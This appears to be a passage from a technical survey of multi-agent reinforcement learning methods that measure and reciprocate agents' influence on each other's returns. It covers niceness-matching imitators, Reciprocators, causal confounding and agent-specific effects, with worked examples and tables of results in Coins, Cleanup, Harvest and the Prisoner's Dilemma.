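**The recipient's rewards must be known.** An agent always knows its own rewards, so it can judge how others treat it. To judge how it treats others, it needs to know their rewards. Assuming that others have the same rewards as it does can reverse the sign of the estimated influence. In Coins, for example, a red player that applied its own rewards to the blue player would conclude that taking red coins hurts blue and that taking blue coins doesn't. Eccles and colleagues prevented this by swapping the colours in the innovator's view, since their method needs both players to face the same game.

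**Co-players' policies change slowly.** Records of old games reflect the policies agents had then, which may have changed since. In the earlier example, the actor would cut down the recipient's apple tree tomorrow if it spared the tree today. Suppose the actor would no longer cut it down tomorrow. Sparing the tree today is now worth 10 to the recipient, but the value estimated from old records is still 0, so cutting it down today looks harmless. This conflicts with the defence against manipulation, which uses old games in the baseline because they resist sudden changes. In the first term, that same resistance is harmful because it delays the effect of new policies on the estimate.

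**The actor has tried the alternatives often enough.** An action that an agent takes once in a thousand steps appears about 262 times in Zhou and colleagues' Coins buffer. Two players can stand on a 5-by-5 grid in 600 ways, even before counting the coins, so most arrangements have no example of that action. There, the network must extrapolate the action's value. With an on-policy baseline, any error in that value hardly affects the scores of common actions, because the rare action has little weight in the average. The error matters a great deal when the rare action is being judged, or when the baseline is uniform or uses the best and worst options.

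Eccles and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied the niceness network to imitators, who sometimes did things the innovator almost never did. They penalized these actions, but found that cooperation often emerged without the penalty, probably because some actions are bad for others under almost any policy. They compare such actions to driving a car without a catalytic converter.

### When is the estimate a causal effect?

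Even plentiful data may be the wrong kind for the question being asked. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes between seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing means learning from an observation what else is likely to be true. Doing means asking what would happen if someone acted, for example whether braking hard would avoid an accident. Imagining means asking afterwards whether the hard braking was what prevented the accident.

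Influence on return depends on the return the recipient would get, on average, if the actor were made to take a given action. A network trained on records learns the average return the recipient gets when the actor has taken that action. These returns are the same if nothing outside the network's input affects both the actor's choice and the recipient's later rewards.

Jaques and colleagues state a similar condition for their social influence reward. The calculation must hold the observed state fixed, and the influencer must choose first, because otherwise each agent's action would be a cause of the other's. For influence on return, the agents may act at the same time, because the effect on return comes after their joint action.

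An estimate of influence from recorded behavior can be wrong when an unobserved variable affects both the recorded agent's choices and the rewards or transitions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls such a decision process confounded. According to *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers generally assume there is no confounding when they train one agent on records of another.

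Suppose the recipient owns an apple tree. It rains half the time, and rain brings more apples. The actor usually shelters under the tree when it rains and eats one apple while there.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the actor shelters | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Recipient's return if the actor shelters | 9 | 1 |
| Recipient's return if it does not | 10 | 2 |

Sheltering lowers the recipient's return by 1 point in any weather. A network that receives the weather as input gives sheltering a score of −0.1 in rain and −0.9 otherwise. If the network receives only the actor's position and action, the score becomes positive. When the actor shelters, it is raining nine times out of ten, so the recipient's average return is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. When the actor does not shelter, the average is 2.8. The overall average is 5.5, so sheltering scores 8.2 − 5.5 = +2.7 and is wrongly counted as helping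 the recipient.

More records would not correct the network's estimate, but adding the weather to its input would. Having the actor decide by coin toss for a while would also work, because sheltering would then be unrelated to rain. The average returns would be 5 with sheltering and 6 without, and sheltering would score −0.5. Lerer and Peysakhovich's debits avoid the problem because they are computed by restarting the game from the same state with each action, which an agent can't do in the middle of a game.

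The actor's memory can also be a hidden cause. An agent with a grudge may turn towards the recipient now and take its coins later. If the network isn't given the history behind the grudge, its estimate will attribute the lost coins to the turn, which was harmless. The estimate can still help predict the loss, but it is a poor measure of the turn's own effect.

### Effects that run through other agents

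A Q-value reflects the later reactions of third parties as well as the recipient's own. Suppose an actor in Cleanup stops cleaning, which would leave the recipient with five fewer apples, but a third player notices and cleans instead. The recipient loses nothing, so the actor's influence is about zero, the sum of a direct effect of −5 and the +5 from the third player's reaction.

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) introduces a way to isolate the part of an action's effect that passes through chosen agents. The main test is a simulation in which an AI and a clinician treat a patient with sepsis. In each round, the AI recommends one of eight treatments, and the clinician can override it. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or recovers sooner. When treatment fails, a different recommendation might have saved the patient, but only because it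 would have led the clinician to override it. In that case, it is not clear that the AI's choice of treatment was at fault.

The method compares three versions of events:

1. The AI makes the alternative recommendation. The program notes what the clinician does from then on.
2. The AI makes its original recommendation, and everything happens as it really did.
3. The AI makes its original recommendation and repeats all its real later ones, but the clinician acts as in the first version.

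The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the third version and the second. It is zero if the clinician never overrides the AI.

This question is counterfactual because it asks what would have happened to one patient whose outcome is already known. The program has to infer which chance events could have produced the actual course of treatment, then replay them with different actions. Records alone can't settle the answer, because two models can produce identical statistics and still imply different answers about whether this patient would have lived. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore assume that the possible outcomes have a fixed ranking, and that a higher random draw never leads to a lower-ranked outcome in the same circumstances. They also assume that the chance events are independent of each other, which rules out hidden common causes.

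The sepsis experiment simulated 100 failed treatments at each level of the clinician's trust in the AI and kept the alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Even at a fairly high trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of these alternatives for the AI had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. The effect shrank as trust rose and vanished when the clinician accepted everything the AI proposed. The assumed ranking is a weak point, because some wrong rankings caused large errors in a separate game where the true model was known. The sepsis results, however, barely changed under five other random rankings.

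A follow-up, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), splits the whole effect into two parts. In one failed treatment, giving vasopressors instead of ventilation at step 10 would have succeeded with a probability of 0.82. The later reactions of the clinician and the AI account for 0.374 of this, and changes in the patient's state account for the other 0.446. The second part is the amount by which the effect would shrink if the agents reacted to the new treatment but the patient's state did not. If it were measured by holding all later actions fixed and changing only the patient's state, the two parts might not add up to the whole effect, because a reaction may help only in a changed state.

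An agent needs the total effect to predict its own return, but the direct effect often seems fairer for deciding whom to repay, since the player who stopped cleaning doesn't deserve credit for the neighbour's work. Nobody seems to have built a reciprocating agent that separates the two effects this way.

### Unknown rewards

An actor that doesn't know what others want can still consider the possibilities. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, in *Be Considerate*, give the actor a set of possible value functions $V$ for the others, with a probability $P(V)$ for each. In the basic version, the actor finishes its task in some state $s'$, and the others act afterwards. The actor then receives a bonus that depends on the state it leaves behind. They propose three versions, where $s_0$ is the initial state:

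$$\sum_V P(V)\,V(s'),\qquad \min_{V:\,P(V)>0}V(s'),\qquad \sum_V P(V)\min\big(V(s'),V(s_0)\big)$$

The first version is an average, the second considers only the worst case, and the third penalizes harm without rewarding help. For example, an agent might leave a nut cake for an unknown visitor, who gains 1 point with probability 0.9 but is allergic and loses 5 with probability 0.1. If leaving no cake is worth 0, leaving one is worth +0.4 on the first version, −5 on the second and −0.5 on the third.

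A "caring coefficient" $\alpha_2$ weights the bonus relative to the actor's own reward. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the bonus in a crafting game in which two agents need the same key to finish their tasks. When both agents acted at once, the bonus used the other agent's rewards instead of a value function.

| Caring coefficient | Actor's return | Other agent's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
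| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The actor loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1/90. When $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1, the actor lets the other agent use the key first, which moves 8 points from the actor to the other agent without changing the total.

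These experiments show how an actor behaves when it is rewarded for considering a second agent, but they hardly test uncertainty about what that agent values, because the actor's bonus uses the agent's actual values or rewards. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open where a realistic set of value functions would come from. Their other agents follow fixed policies, so none of them learns to exploit the actor's consideration. The average also depends on the scale of each value function, so a possible visitor whose values are much larger than the others' dominates the result.

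### No reward signal

Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, go further and use no rewards or values at all. Their Intended Cooperation Values need only the agents' policies. The idea is that a good move often makes it clearer to teammates what they should do. They measure a teammate's certainty as

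$$\log|\mathcal{A}^j| - H(A^j\mid s),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}^j|$ is the number of actions the teammate has and $H$ is the entropy of its policy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. If a teammate with four equally likely moves sees a door open and now goes left with probability 0.85, and each other way with 0.05, its certainty rises from 0 to 0.80.

When several agents move at once, the method must separate their effects. It applies their moves one at a time in a random order. After each move, it recalculates the policies of the agents yet to move and credits the agent that just moved with the change in those policies' certainty. Each agent's score is its average credit over many orders and steps. This is much like the Shapley value, which divides the proceeds of a joint project by what each member adds, averaged over all the orders in which they could join. A second score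 rewards moves that make agents' policies more alike, which the method checks by computing what each agent would do in the other's place.

Selmonaj and colleagues compared these scores with changes in learned value functions. The two agreed well across 500 episodes of a foraging game where agents must surround the same apple. In one example, an agent stepped below an apple, and its teammates became surer of where to go and better off. The two agreed less closely in simulated football, though before one goal the teammates made the player with the ball more decisive.

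In a game of tag, the prey became more certain that it should run as predators closed in, while its value fell. Threats can therefore raise an agent's certainty, just as help can. Certainty is a reasonable stand-in for help among teammates, but in a mixed-motive game it cannot replace the recipient's rewards. The method also assumes that agents see the full state. If a teammate doesn't notice a helpful move, its policy doesn't change, and the mover gets no credit.

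### Help from an unseen giver

Sometimes an agent never finds out that another agent helped it. Malenfant and Richards study this in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* with a small game called the Manitokan task. The name comes from a practice among Indigenous nations of the North American plains of leaving goods at effigies for others to use. Two agents each have a locked door, but they share a single key. An agent receives a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent receives another 1 when both doors are open, so the first agent to use the key should drop it for the other. Each agent sees only the 3-by-3 area around it, and an agent that finds the key can't tell whether the other has ever held it. A game lasts at most 150 steps.

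Someone with access to the whole game could still score the gift. Suppose the recipient would find a dropped key and open its door half the time. Ignoring discounting, dropping the key is then worth 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 to the recipient, and keeping it is worth 0. If the first agent drops the key one time in ten, the baseline is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, and dropping the key scores 0.75 − 0.075 = +0.675. The recipient can't calculate this because it sees only the key on the ground and has no record of the other agent dropping it.

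Malenfant and Richards trained nine algorithms, with ten runs of each. All of them obtained the shared reward less often than agents moving at random, even though giving carries no penalty here and also rewards the giver. COMA, despite its counterfactual baseline, almost stopped dropping the key and also lost most of its individual rewards. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help.

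Showing each agent its own last action did help. Ordinary policy-gradient agents then did much better than random, though their success varied widely. COMA and the two other specialised methods in that test still failed. A further correction, which accounts for how the chance of the shared reward changes as policies change, made success steadier. The correction works best when each agent calculates it from its own policy alone, but the agent must know which part of its reward is shared.

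These remedies help the giver connect its gift with the later reward. But the recipient still doesn't know who gave the gift, so an agent that reciprocates good treatment can't tell whom to help in return. Malenfant and Richards suggest that agents could instead learn to predict what others do out of sight.

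## Do agents that match each other's influence learn to cooperate?

In 2019, Eccles and colleagues built agents that act on niceness, an estimate of how much one agent's actions raise or lower another's expected return. These agents don't need actions to be labeled "cooperate" or "defect". An innovator learns only from the game's rewards, while an imitator is also penalized when its recent niceness differs from the innovator's. If the imitator matches well, the innovator soon gets the same treatment it gives, so it has a selfish reason to help.

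### The penalty for a difference

At each step $t$, the imitator receives an extra reward of

$$r_{\text{int}}(t) = -\big(N_{\text{im}}(t)-N_{\text{inv}}(t)\big)^2,$$

where each $N$ is the discounted sum of an agent's past niceness. Eccles and colleagues rescale this penalty and add it to the game reward, with a weight that they tuned for each game. (Their printed formula divides the penalty by its own mean. The mean is negative, so this would turn the penalty into a bonus, and they presumably meant the mean's absolute size.) With several imitators, each one compares itself with the innovator separately.

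The memory weight $\lambda$, which was 0.95 in every experiment, determines how long after being harmed an imitator can reduce its penalty by retaliating. Suppose the innovator takes one of the imitator's coins, which scores −1, and nothing else that scores happens. Ten steps later, the innovator's sum has faded to −0.95¹⁰, or about −0.60. If the imitator has done nothing, its penalty at that step is 0.36. If it takes one of the innovator's coins, its own sum becomes −1, the gap shrinks to 0.40 and the penalty falls to 0.16. Both sums then fade at the same rate, so the retaliation keeps the penalty lower at every later step. But from the fourteenth step on, the innovator's sum is closer to 0 than to −1, so retaliating would widen the gap.

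With $\lambda = 0.8$, the imitator would have only three steps to retaliate, which is often too few to reach a coin. With $\lambda = 0.99$, it would have 68 steps, and the innovator might have trouble learning what the punishment was for. Eccles and colleagues describe this as a balance between two of Axelrod's features of tit-for-tat, being provocable and being forgiving. They turned the other two features, being clear and being nice, into design rules. A clear imitator must respond within the same episode. A nice imitator must not start training by harming the innovator, because the innovator might then never discover that helping earns it more reward.

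The penalty is also zero when both agents are equally unkind, so any incentive to cooperate must come from the innovator's self-interest. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proposes a graded form of tit-for-tat in which each agent maximises its own return plus $\alpha$ times its partner's. The agent sets $\alpha$ to its estimate of the weight that its partner places on the agent's return, plus a small bonus to give the partner the benefit of the doubt. Two such agents should become steadily more cooperative, but the proposal includes no experiments.

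### One network for two agents

An imitator needs a niceness sum for itself and one for the innovator, but it trains only one niceness network, which scores the innovator. To score itself without access to the innovator's rewards, it feeds its own states and actions into the same network, as if the two agents had swapped roles. This is valid only if the game is symmetric, with the same actions, observations and payoffs for both agents.

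As a side effect, using one network lets the imitator match the innovator's generosity without knowing how generous the innovator is. An on-policy baseline gives a steadily generous innovator an average score of zero, and the imitator's score uses the same baseline. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the innovator cooperates with probability $p$ and the imitator with probability $q$, the innovator averages 0 and the imitator averages $2(q-p)$. Their average scores are therefore equal exactly when they cooperate equally often.

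Because the network scores the innovator's rarest actions unreliably, Eccles and colleagues added a second penalty, proportional to $D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{im}}\,\|\,\hat\pi_{\text{inv}})$, where $\hat\pi_{\text{inv}}$ is the imitator's estimate of the innovator's policy. The divergence depends on the order of the two policies. With two actions, if the imitator takes one 10% of the time and the innovator takes it 0.1% of the time, the divergence is 0.37. If the rates are swapped, it is 0.10. So the penalty mainly discourages the imitator from doing things the innovator almost never does.

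People often cooperate in situations that aren't symmetric. Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning*, studied a game with four players in separate rooms. A player who collects a coin of another player's colour loses 1 point, and the other player gains 2. In the circular version, each room has coins only of the next player's colour, so nobody can directly repay the player who helps them. Agents using ordinary tit-for-tat earned about 64 points per 100 steps as a group when the coins let them help each other in pairs, but only 6 in the circle. A version of tit-for-tat extended to look for cycles of cooperation earned 65 there. When the agents had to infer from play who was cooperating, the group still earned about 58, but a single player could then do better by defecting. Niceness matching would presumably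 fail in the circle too, because an imitator can't repay an innovator whose return it doesn't affect.

### Results in Coins, Cleanup and Harvest

Eccles and colleagues compared groups of selfish agents with groups containing one innovator and one or more imitators. Some imitators used the niceness network, while others matched a hand-coded measure of helpfulness, which tests whether matching works when an agent doesn't also have to learn what counts as help.

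| Game | Group with imitators | Hand-coded score |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 1 innovator, 1 imitator | −1 for taking a coin of the other player's colour |
| Cleanup | 1 innovator, 4 imitators | +1 for removing waste from the river |
| Harvest | 1 innovator, 4 imitators | For each apple eaten, the number of other apples within two steps, up to 3 |

The Harvest measure is the crudest. It depends on which apples an agent eats, so an agent that stops eating to let the orchard recover gets no credit.

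In Coins, both kinds of imitator raised the total reward, and more of the coins went to players of the matching colour. In Cleanup, groups with imitators cleaned and earned far more than selfish groups. The niceness network did almost as well as the hand-coded measure, although it was not programmed to treat cleaning as helpful. In a typical episode, the innovator went to the river from time to time, several imitators joined it, and everyone then ate the apples that grew.

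Cooperation took longer to develop in Harvest. For each apple, Eccles and colleagues recorded what fraction of the episode had passed when an agent ate it. Even harvesting would give an average of 0.5, but the selfish agents averaged 0.1, so they stripped the orchard almost at once. Groups with imitators declined in the same way early in training, as the agents got better at collecting apples, but then recovered. Groups with hand-coded imitators recovered sooner and ended up with more apples. Even the trained niceness groups came fairly close to emptying the orchard. Eccles and colleagues suggest that reciprocity is easier to learn when apples are scarce, because eating one then affects the other agents more.

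These are clear improvements over selfish agents, but Eccles and colleagues did not run any other method of producing cooperation in Cleanup or Harvest for comparison.

### Are the imitators really reciprocating?

A group might earn more for reasons unrelated to reciprocity, so Eccles and colleagues checked whether the imitators were responding to the innovator. They trained a neural network on recorded games of Cleanup to predict each agent's next action. The network has a link from each agent to every other, and the link's strength, called its edge norm, measures how much the first agent's behaviour helps predict the second's.

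| Group | Innovator to imitator | Imitator to innovator | Imitator to imitator | Selfish agent to selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents | – | – | – | 0.27 |
| Hand-coded imitators | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 | – |
| Niceness imitators | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.22 | – |

The hand-coded imitators clearly follow the innovator. The evidence for the niceness imitators is weaker, since their value of 0.35 is not far above the 0.27 for selfish agents, though it is well above the other two values in its row. A strong link also shows only that the innovator's behaviour helps predict the imitators' behaviour, not that the imitators help in response to being helped.

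Two further experiments in Cleanup are more convincing. In one, Eccles and colleagues removed parts of the imitator's reward. When imitators only had to stay close to the innovator's policy, the group did no better than selfish agents. Copying a policy over many episodes doesn't make an imitator react to what the innovator has just done. Groups with only the niceness penalty cooperated less consistently across training runs than groups with both penalties.

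The other experiment filled the game with copies of an innovator that had learned to clean alongside four imitators, and let the copies continue learning. Cleaning and rewards soon fell. The innovator had learned to clean because doing so increased its reward when imitators were present, and the copies learned that this was no longer true without them.

To cooperate, people seem to need to know who has contributed, which niceness matching leaves out. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 120 people played Cleanup in groups of five. Groups cleaned and earned much more when players could tell each other apart and see how much each had contributed than when everyone else looked the same. Hughes and colleagues argue that niceness imitators would not show this difference, because they respond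 to how nice the behaviour is and not to whose it is. That is true of the 2019 agents, which receive the innovator's states and actions directly. An imitator that had to recognise the innovator by sight would probably also do worse when players looked the same.

The agents that Hughes and colleagues built instead compare how much they have cleaned with the group average. Their penalty for falling below the average is about 15 times their penalty for exceeding it by the same amount, whereas the 2019 penalty is the same in both directions. Like the human players, these agents cooperated less when anonymous and took turns at the river. But their reward requires someone to specify in advance that cleaning is the contribution that counts.

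### Why did taking a coin score only −0.35?

Eccles and colleagues examined what the niceness network had learned in Coins by running the trained agents for 100 episodes and averaging the network's scores for the innovator's actions. The average was −0.35 when the innovator took the imitator's coin, −0.004 when it took its own, and 0.007 when it took no coin. The network had learned to identify the one harmful kind of action without being given the rules. However, the imitator immediately loses 2 points when the innovator takes its coin, nearly six times the size of the −0.35 score.

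Eccles and colleagues don't discuss the difference, but the baseline probably already includes most of the loss. Just before the pickup, the innovator is next to the coin, so the pickup is partly predictable from its position. If it takes the coin from there with probability $p$ and otherwise never takes it, the baseline includes an expected loss of $2p$ and the pickup scores $-2(1-p)$. That equals −0.35 when $p$ is about 0.83. A lower $p$ would give the same score if an innovator that passed up the coin now might come back for it later.

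On this account, the missing harm is counted in the steps leading up to the pickup. Suppose the imitator's expected loss from this coin is 0.4 points when the innovator is three steps away, 1.2 at two steps, 1.65 at one step and 2 once the coin is gone. Ignoring discounting, the three moves score −0.8, −0.45 and −0.35. Eccles and colleagues show two frames from one episode that fit this pattern. Before the innovator had picked anything up, the network rated moves towards the imitator's coin lowest and moves away from it highest.

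If this is right, the small score does little harm to the method, because an imitator compares sums over many steps. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the scores for the three moves in the example add up to about −1.5 at the moment of the pickup. The small score would be a serious problem for an agent that judged only the pickup.

### Clear replies and graded replies

In Coins, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which switches between a cooperative and a selfish policy, came close to perfect cooperation. Neither kind of imitator did as well. *The Imitation Game* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a short version of the same work, attributes this to the imitators' less clear replies.

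A selfish learner has to discover from its own rewards that taking the other player's coins leads to retaliation. It gains 1 point when it takes one of those coins and loses 2 when the imitator retaliates by taking one of its own, so taking coins lowers its total reward only if the imitator retaliates more than half the time. An imitator that becomes slightly greedier for a dozen steps may not retaliate that often, and the learner might not detect the change among everything else that affects its reward. By contrast, approximate Markov tit-for-tat stops cooperating altogether.

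The results from the hand-coded imitators somewhat support this explanation. Their measure of harm in Coins is exact, and they still fell short, so errors in the niceness network can't be the only reason. But the two methods differ in other ways. Lerer and Peysakhovich kept their fully trained agent fixed while the selfish partner learned, whereas an imitator is still learning while the innovator learns from it. Eccles and colleagues also rebuilt the game, so they give no side-by-side scores.

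They expect graded matching to be the better choice in three kinds of environment. One is where an agent has no accurate simulator, or simulating takes too long. Lerer and Peysakhovich found it difficult to replace their simulations with learned Q-values, because bias adds up from step to step and the estimates have to be accurate even in situations that two cooperators would never reach. A niceness sum also accumulates errors, but their effect gradually fades.

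Some games allow many ways to cooperate. In Cleanup, for example, maximising the group's total reward doesn't determine who cleans and who eats. An agent that matches others' influence doesn't need a cooperative policy chosen in advance, but matching pushes everyone towards the same amount of cleaning, even if a group with specialised cleaners would earn more.

In the last case, cooperation comes in degrees. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* makes the same argument, since neither full cooperation nor full defection may be a sensible reply to a partner that cooperates partially. It compares graded cooperation to laws, which forbid especially harmful acts but do not require people to help each other as much as possible.

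Eccles and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that an agent learns what to reciprocate but responds by switching sharply between policies. Morri and colleagues have since built something close to this, an agent that learns a cooperative and a punishing policy while it plays. It also keeps a running total of how much worse its partner's actions are than what it would expect from a cooperative one. This measure is much like influence on return with a cooperative baseline and the sign reversed. When the total passes a threshold, the agent punishes for a fixed number of steps and then starts again.

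In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives the pair 6 points per round, two ordinary learners together earned 2. An ordinary learner and the switching agent earned a combined 5.99, without prior training. When the agent always cooperated instead, its partner exploited it, earning 3.7 points per round to the agent's 0.7.

The advantage disappeared in a small two-player version of Cleanup. An ordinary learner and its partner together earned 14 points when the partner was another ordinary learner, 18 when it was an agent that always cooperated, and 16 when it was the switching agent. The results varied too much between runs to rank the three pairs. The learner cleaned the river somewhat more when its partner could punish it, but the punishing policy relied heavily on a beam that puts the other player out of action for five steps, during which it can't clean.

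## Do agents that repay influence bring others to cooperate?

The imitators of Eccles and colleagues lose reward whenever their recent niceness differs from the innovator's. Another approach keeps track of what one agent owes another. Zhou and colleagues built agents called Reciprocators, which earn extra reward for answering help with help and harm with harm. In the same year, *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced LASE, whose agents give part of their own reward to co-players that have just helped them. Both methods use influence on return to decide whom to repay, and are designed so that a partner that learns only from its own reward gains by helping.

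### A running balance of help and harm

A Reciprocator $r$ keeps a separate influence balance with every other agent $i$:

$$B_t = B_{t-1} + I_{i\to r}(t) - I_{r\to i}(t)$$

The balance rises when the partner raises the Reciprocator's expected return, and falls when the Reciprocator raises the partner's. If it didn't fall, the Reciprocator would keep repaying a single favour for the rest of the game. The idea comes from Lerer and Peysakhovich's debits, but those count what the partner gained, while the balance counts what the partner did to the Reciprocator.

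At each step the Reciprocator receives a reciprocal reward on top of its game reward:

$$r^{\text{rec}}_t = B_{t-1}\cdot I_{r\to i}(t)$$

The product is positive when the Reciprocator helps an agent that it owes, and also when it harms an agent that has harmed it.

The table shows a Reciprocator playing three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players have cooperated half the time so far, and only effects within the round count, so cooperating has an influence of +1 and defecting −1.

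| Round | Partner | Reciprocator | Influence received | Influence given | Reciprocal reward | New balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | +1 | −1 | 0 × −1 = 0 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | +1 | +1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | −1 | +1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 |

After round 3, the Reciprocator's balance is zero. If it had defected again in round 2, its reciprocal reward would have been −2 and the balance would have risen to 4. Zhou and colleagues multiply the reciprocal reward by 5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so in round 2 cooperating earns 10 extra points and defecting loses 10. These amounts far outweigh the one point a player gains by defecting.

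Unlike niceness sums, this balance does not fade with time, so a Reciprocator can repay a favour whenever the game allows it, but a wrong estimate stays in the balance too. The method also needs more information than niceness matching, because a Reciprocator has to know the partner's rewards to calculate $I_{r\to i}$.

### Changing what the partner learns

The Reciprocator receives the reciprocal reward, but the reward is meant to change the partner's Q-values. If the Reciprocator retaliates against defections often enough, the partner's later loss outweighs its immediate gain, as with the imitators in Coins. Defecting then has a lower Q-value than cooperating, so a partner that maximizes only its own reward should learn to cooperate.

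In opponent shaping, an agent acts to steer how another agent learns. The first such method, LOLA, by Foerster and colleagues, takes the other player's next learning step into account, so it needs that player's policy parameters or a model of them. A later method, Model-Free Opponent Shaping (MFOS), needs no such model, but it trains over many complete training runs against opponents that restart from scratch each time.

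Reciprocators use ordinary reinforcement learning, without practising on other agents beforehand. A Reciprocator maximises the sum of its two rewards within one episode and doesn't plan to shape its partner, so any effect on the partner's later policy is a by-product of repaying it. Zhou and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the hand-chosen weight between the two rewards.

### Results in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins

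Zhou and colleagues first tested the method in a version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where agents calculate their expected returns exactly. Each entry in the table is the average reward of the agent on the left when it plays the agent at the top.

| | Reciprocator | Ordinary learner | LOLA | MFOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocator** | −1.06 | −1.03 | −1.05 | −1.06 |
| **Ordinary learner** | −1.06 | −1.98 | −1.52 | −1.88 |
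| **LOLA** | −1.08 | −1.30 | −1.09 | −1.02 |
| **MFOS** | −0.98 | −0.65 | −1.02 | −1.01 |

Two ordinary learners again end up close to permanent defection. When an ordinary learner plays a Reciprocator instead, it gets −1.06 and the Reciprocator gets −1.03, so both cooperate nearly all the time. MFOS gets −0.98 against a Reciprocator, which gets −1.06. Against an ordinary learner, MFOS gets −0.65 and the learner gets −1.88.

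A shaper can also teach its partner to be exploited, and *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports the same result with language models. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners settled on mutual defection and each earned 1 point per round, while a model trained to shape its opponent averaged 3.96.

In Coins, Zhou and colleagues paired a Reciprocator with an ordinary learner. The learner shifted towards coins of its own colour, and both players ended up with positive rewards. The learner still picked up about as many coins as before, so it had changed which coins it preferred and was not just collecting fewer. MFOS mostly reached the coins first, which kept the learner from collecting many.

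Two Reciprocators did better still, each earning about 8 points per 32 steps. Foerster and colleagues had reported about 2 for LOLA when it has to model its opponent, but the comparison is loose because that number comes from an earlier paper. The 8 points are also hard to interpret because the paper gives two conflicting penalties for losing a coin, 1 and 2. Players who collected just as fast but ignored colour would each earn about 4 with the smaller penalty and 0 with the larger. The share of own-colour coins, which doesn't depend on the penalty, also rose.

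Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that when both players get reciprocal rewards, as in this second experiment, the game may no longer be much of a dilemma. They answer that the reward is for repayment, not for cooperation as such. That is a fair reply, but the pairing with an ordinary learner is still the better evidence, because there the partner's rewards are exactly those of the original game.

### Why cooperation rises and falls

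When agents learned from sampled rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma instead of exact calculations, the Reciprocator again taught an ordinary learner to cooperate. But its own cooperation then went up and down. Zhou and colleagues explain the cycle as follows:

1. Early in training the learner's moves vary, so its influence is large. The Reciprocator learns to play something like tit-for-tat, and the learner learns to cooperate.
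2. The learner becomes predictable. Its cooperation then barely departs from the on-policy baseline, and scores only 0.04 if it cooperates 98% of the time. The balance shrinks towards zero.
3. The game reward now dominates, and the Reciprocator starts to exploit the learner.
4. Each defection harms the learner, so the Reciprocator's debt grows and further defections cost it reciprocal reward. The learner also defects more often, which makes its influence large again. The Reciprocator goes back to cooperating.

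We can estimate where step 3 begins. Cooperating always has 2 points more influence than defecting, so with a weight of 5 it earns $5 \times B \times 2 = 10B$ more reciprocal reward, while defecting gains 1 point in the game. If the Reciprocator considers only the current round, it needs a balance $B$ above 0.1 to keep cooperating. A partner who cooperates 98% of the time adds only 0.04 to the balance per round.

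This behavior in a trained agent follows from the zero-average property of on-policy scores. The method encourages partners most while they are still changing and stops rewarding them once they become reliable. Zhou and colleagues see some benefit in this, since a Reciprocator needn't keep sacrificing reward for a partner whose policy no longer changes. But as a result, a partner that has learned to cooperate is exploited for a while.

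### An outside test of Reciprocators

Before entering a Reciprocator in a set of tournaments, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, tested whether it could shape an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They required success in at least five of eight training runs. It succeeded in none when they used the formula in Zhou and colleagues' paper, but in all eight when they used the code Zhou and colleagues released. The effect is therefore real, but the published description isn't enough to reproduce it.

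Reciprocators did less well in the tournaments. Every pair of methods played 50 matches of 20 rounds, and points counted from the first match, while the agents were still learning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent got 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Reciprocators averaged 1.64 points per round and came seventh out of nine. Against the ordinary learner, they averaged 1.08 and it averaged 1.93, so there was little stable cooperation between them. Reciprocators did this poorly even though each was given its opponent's policy and payoffs, and 2,048 unscored practice matches before each update.

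Reciprocators did much better against copies of themselves, scoring second-highest among the entrants in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They won the tournament in Chicken, where the worst outcome is when neither player yields. They came last in Stag Hunt, where both players do best by hunting a stag together, but either can safely hunt a hare alone.

They also came last in Coins, but that result means little because each pairing lasted 16 episodes, and in the original paper the effect appears only after about 25. Lee and colleagues' preliminary check in Coins was also inconclusive, because a pair of ordinary learners passed it in one of two control runs.

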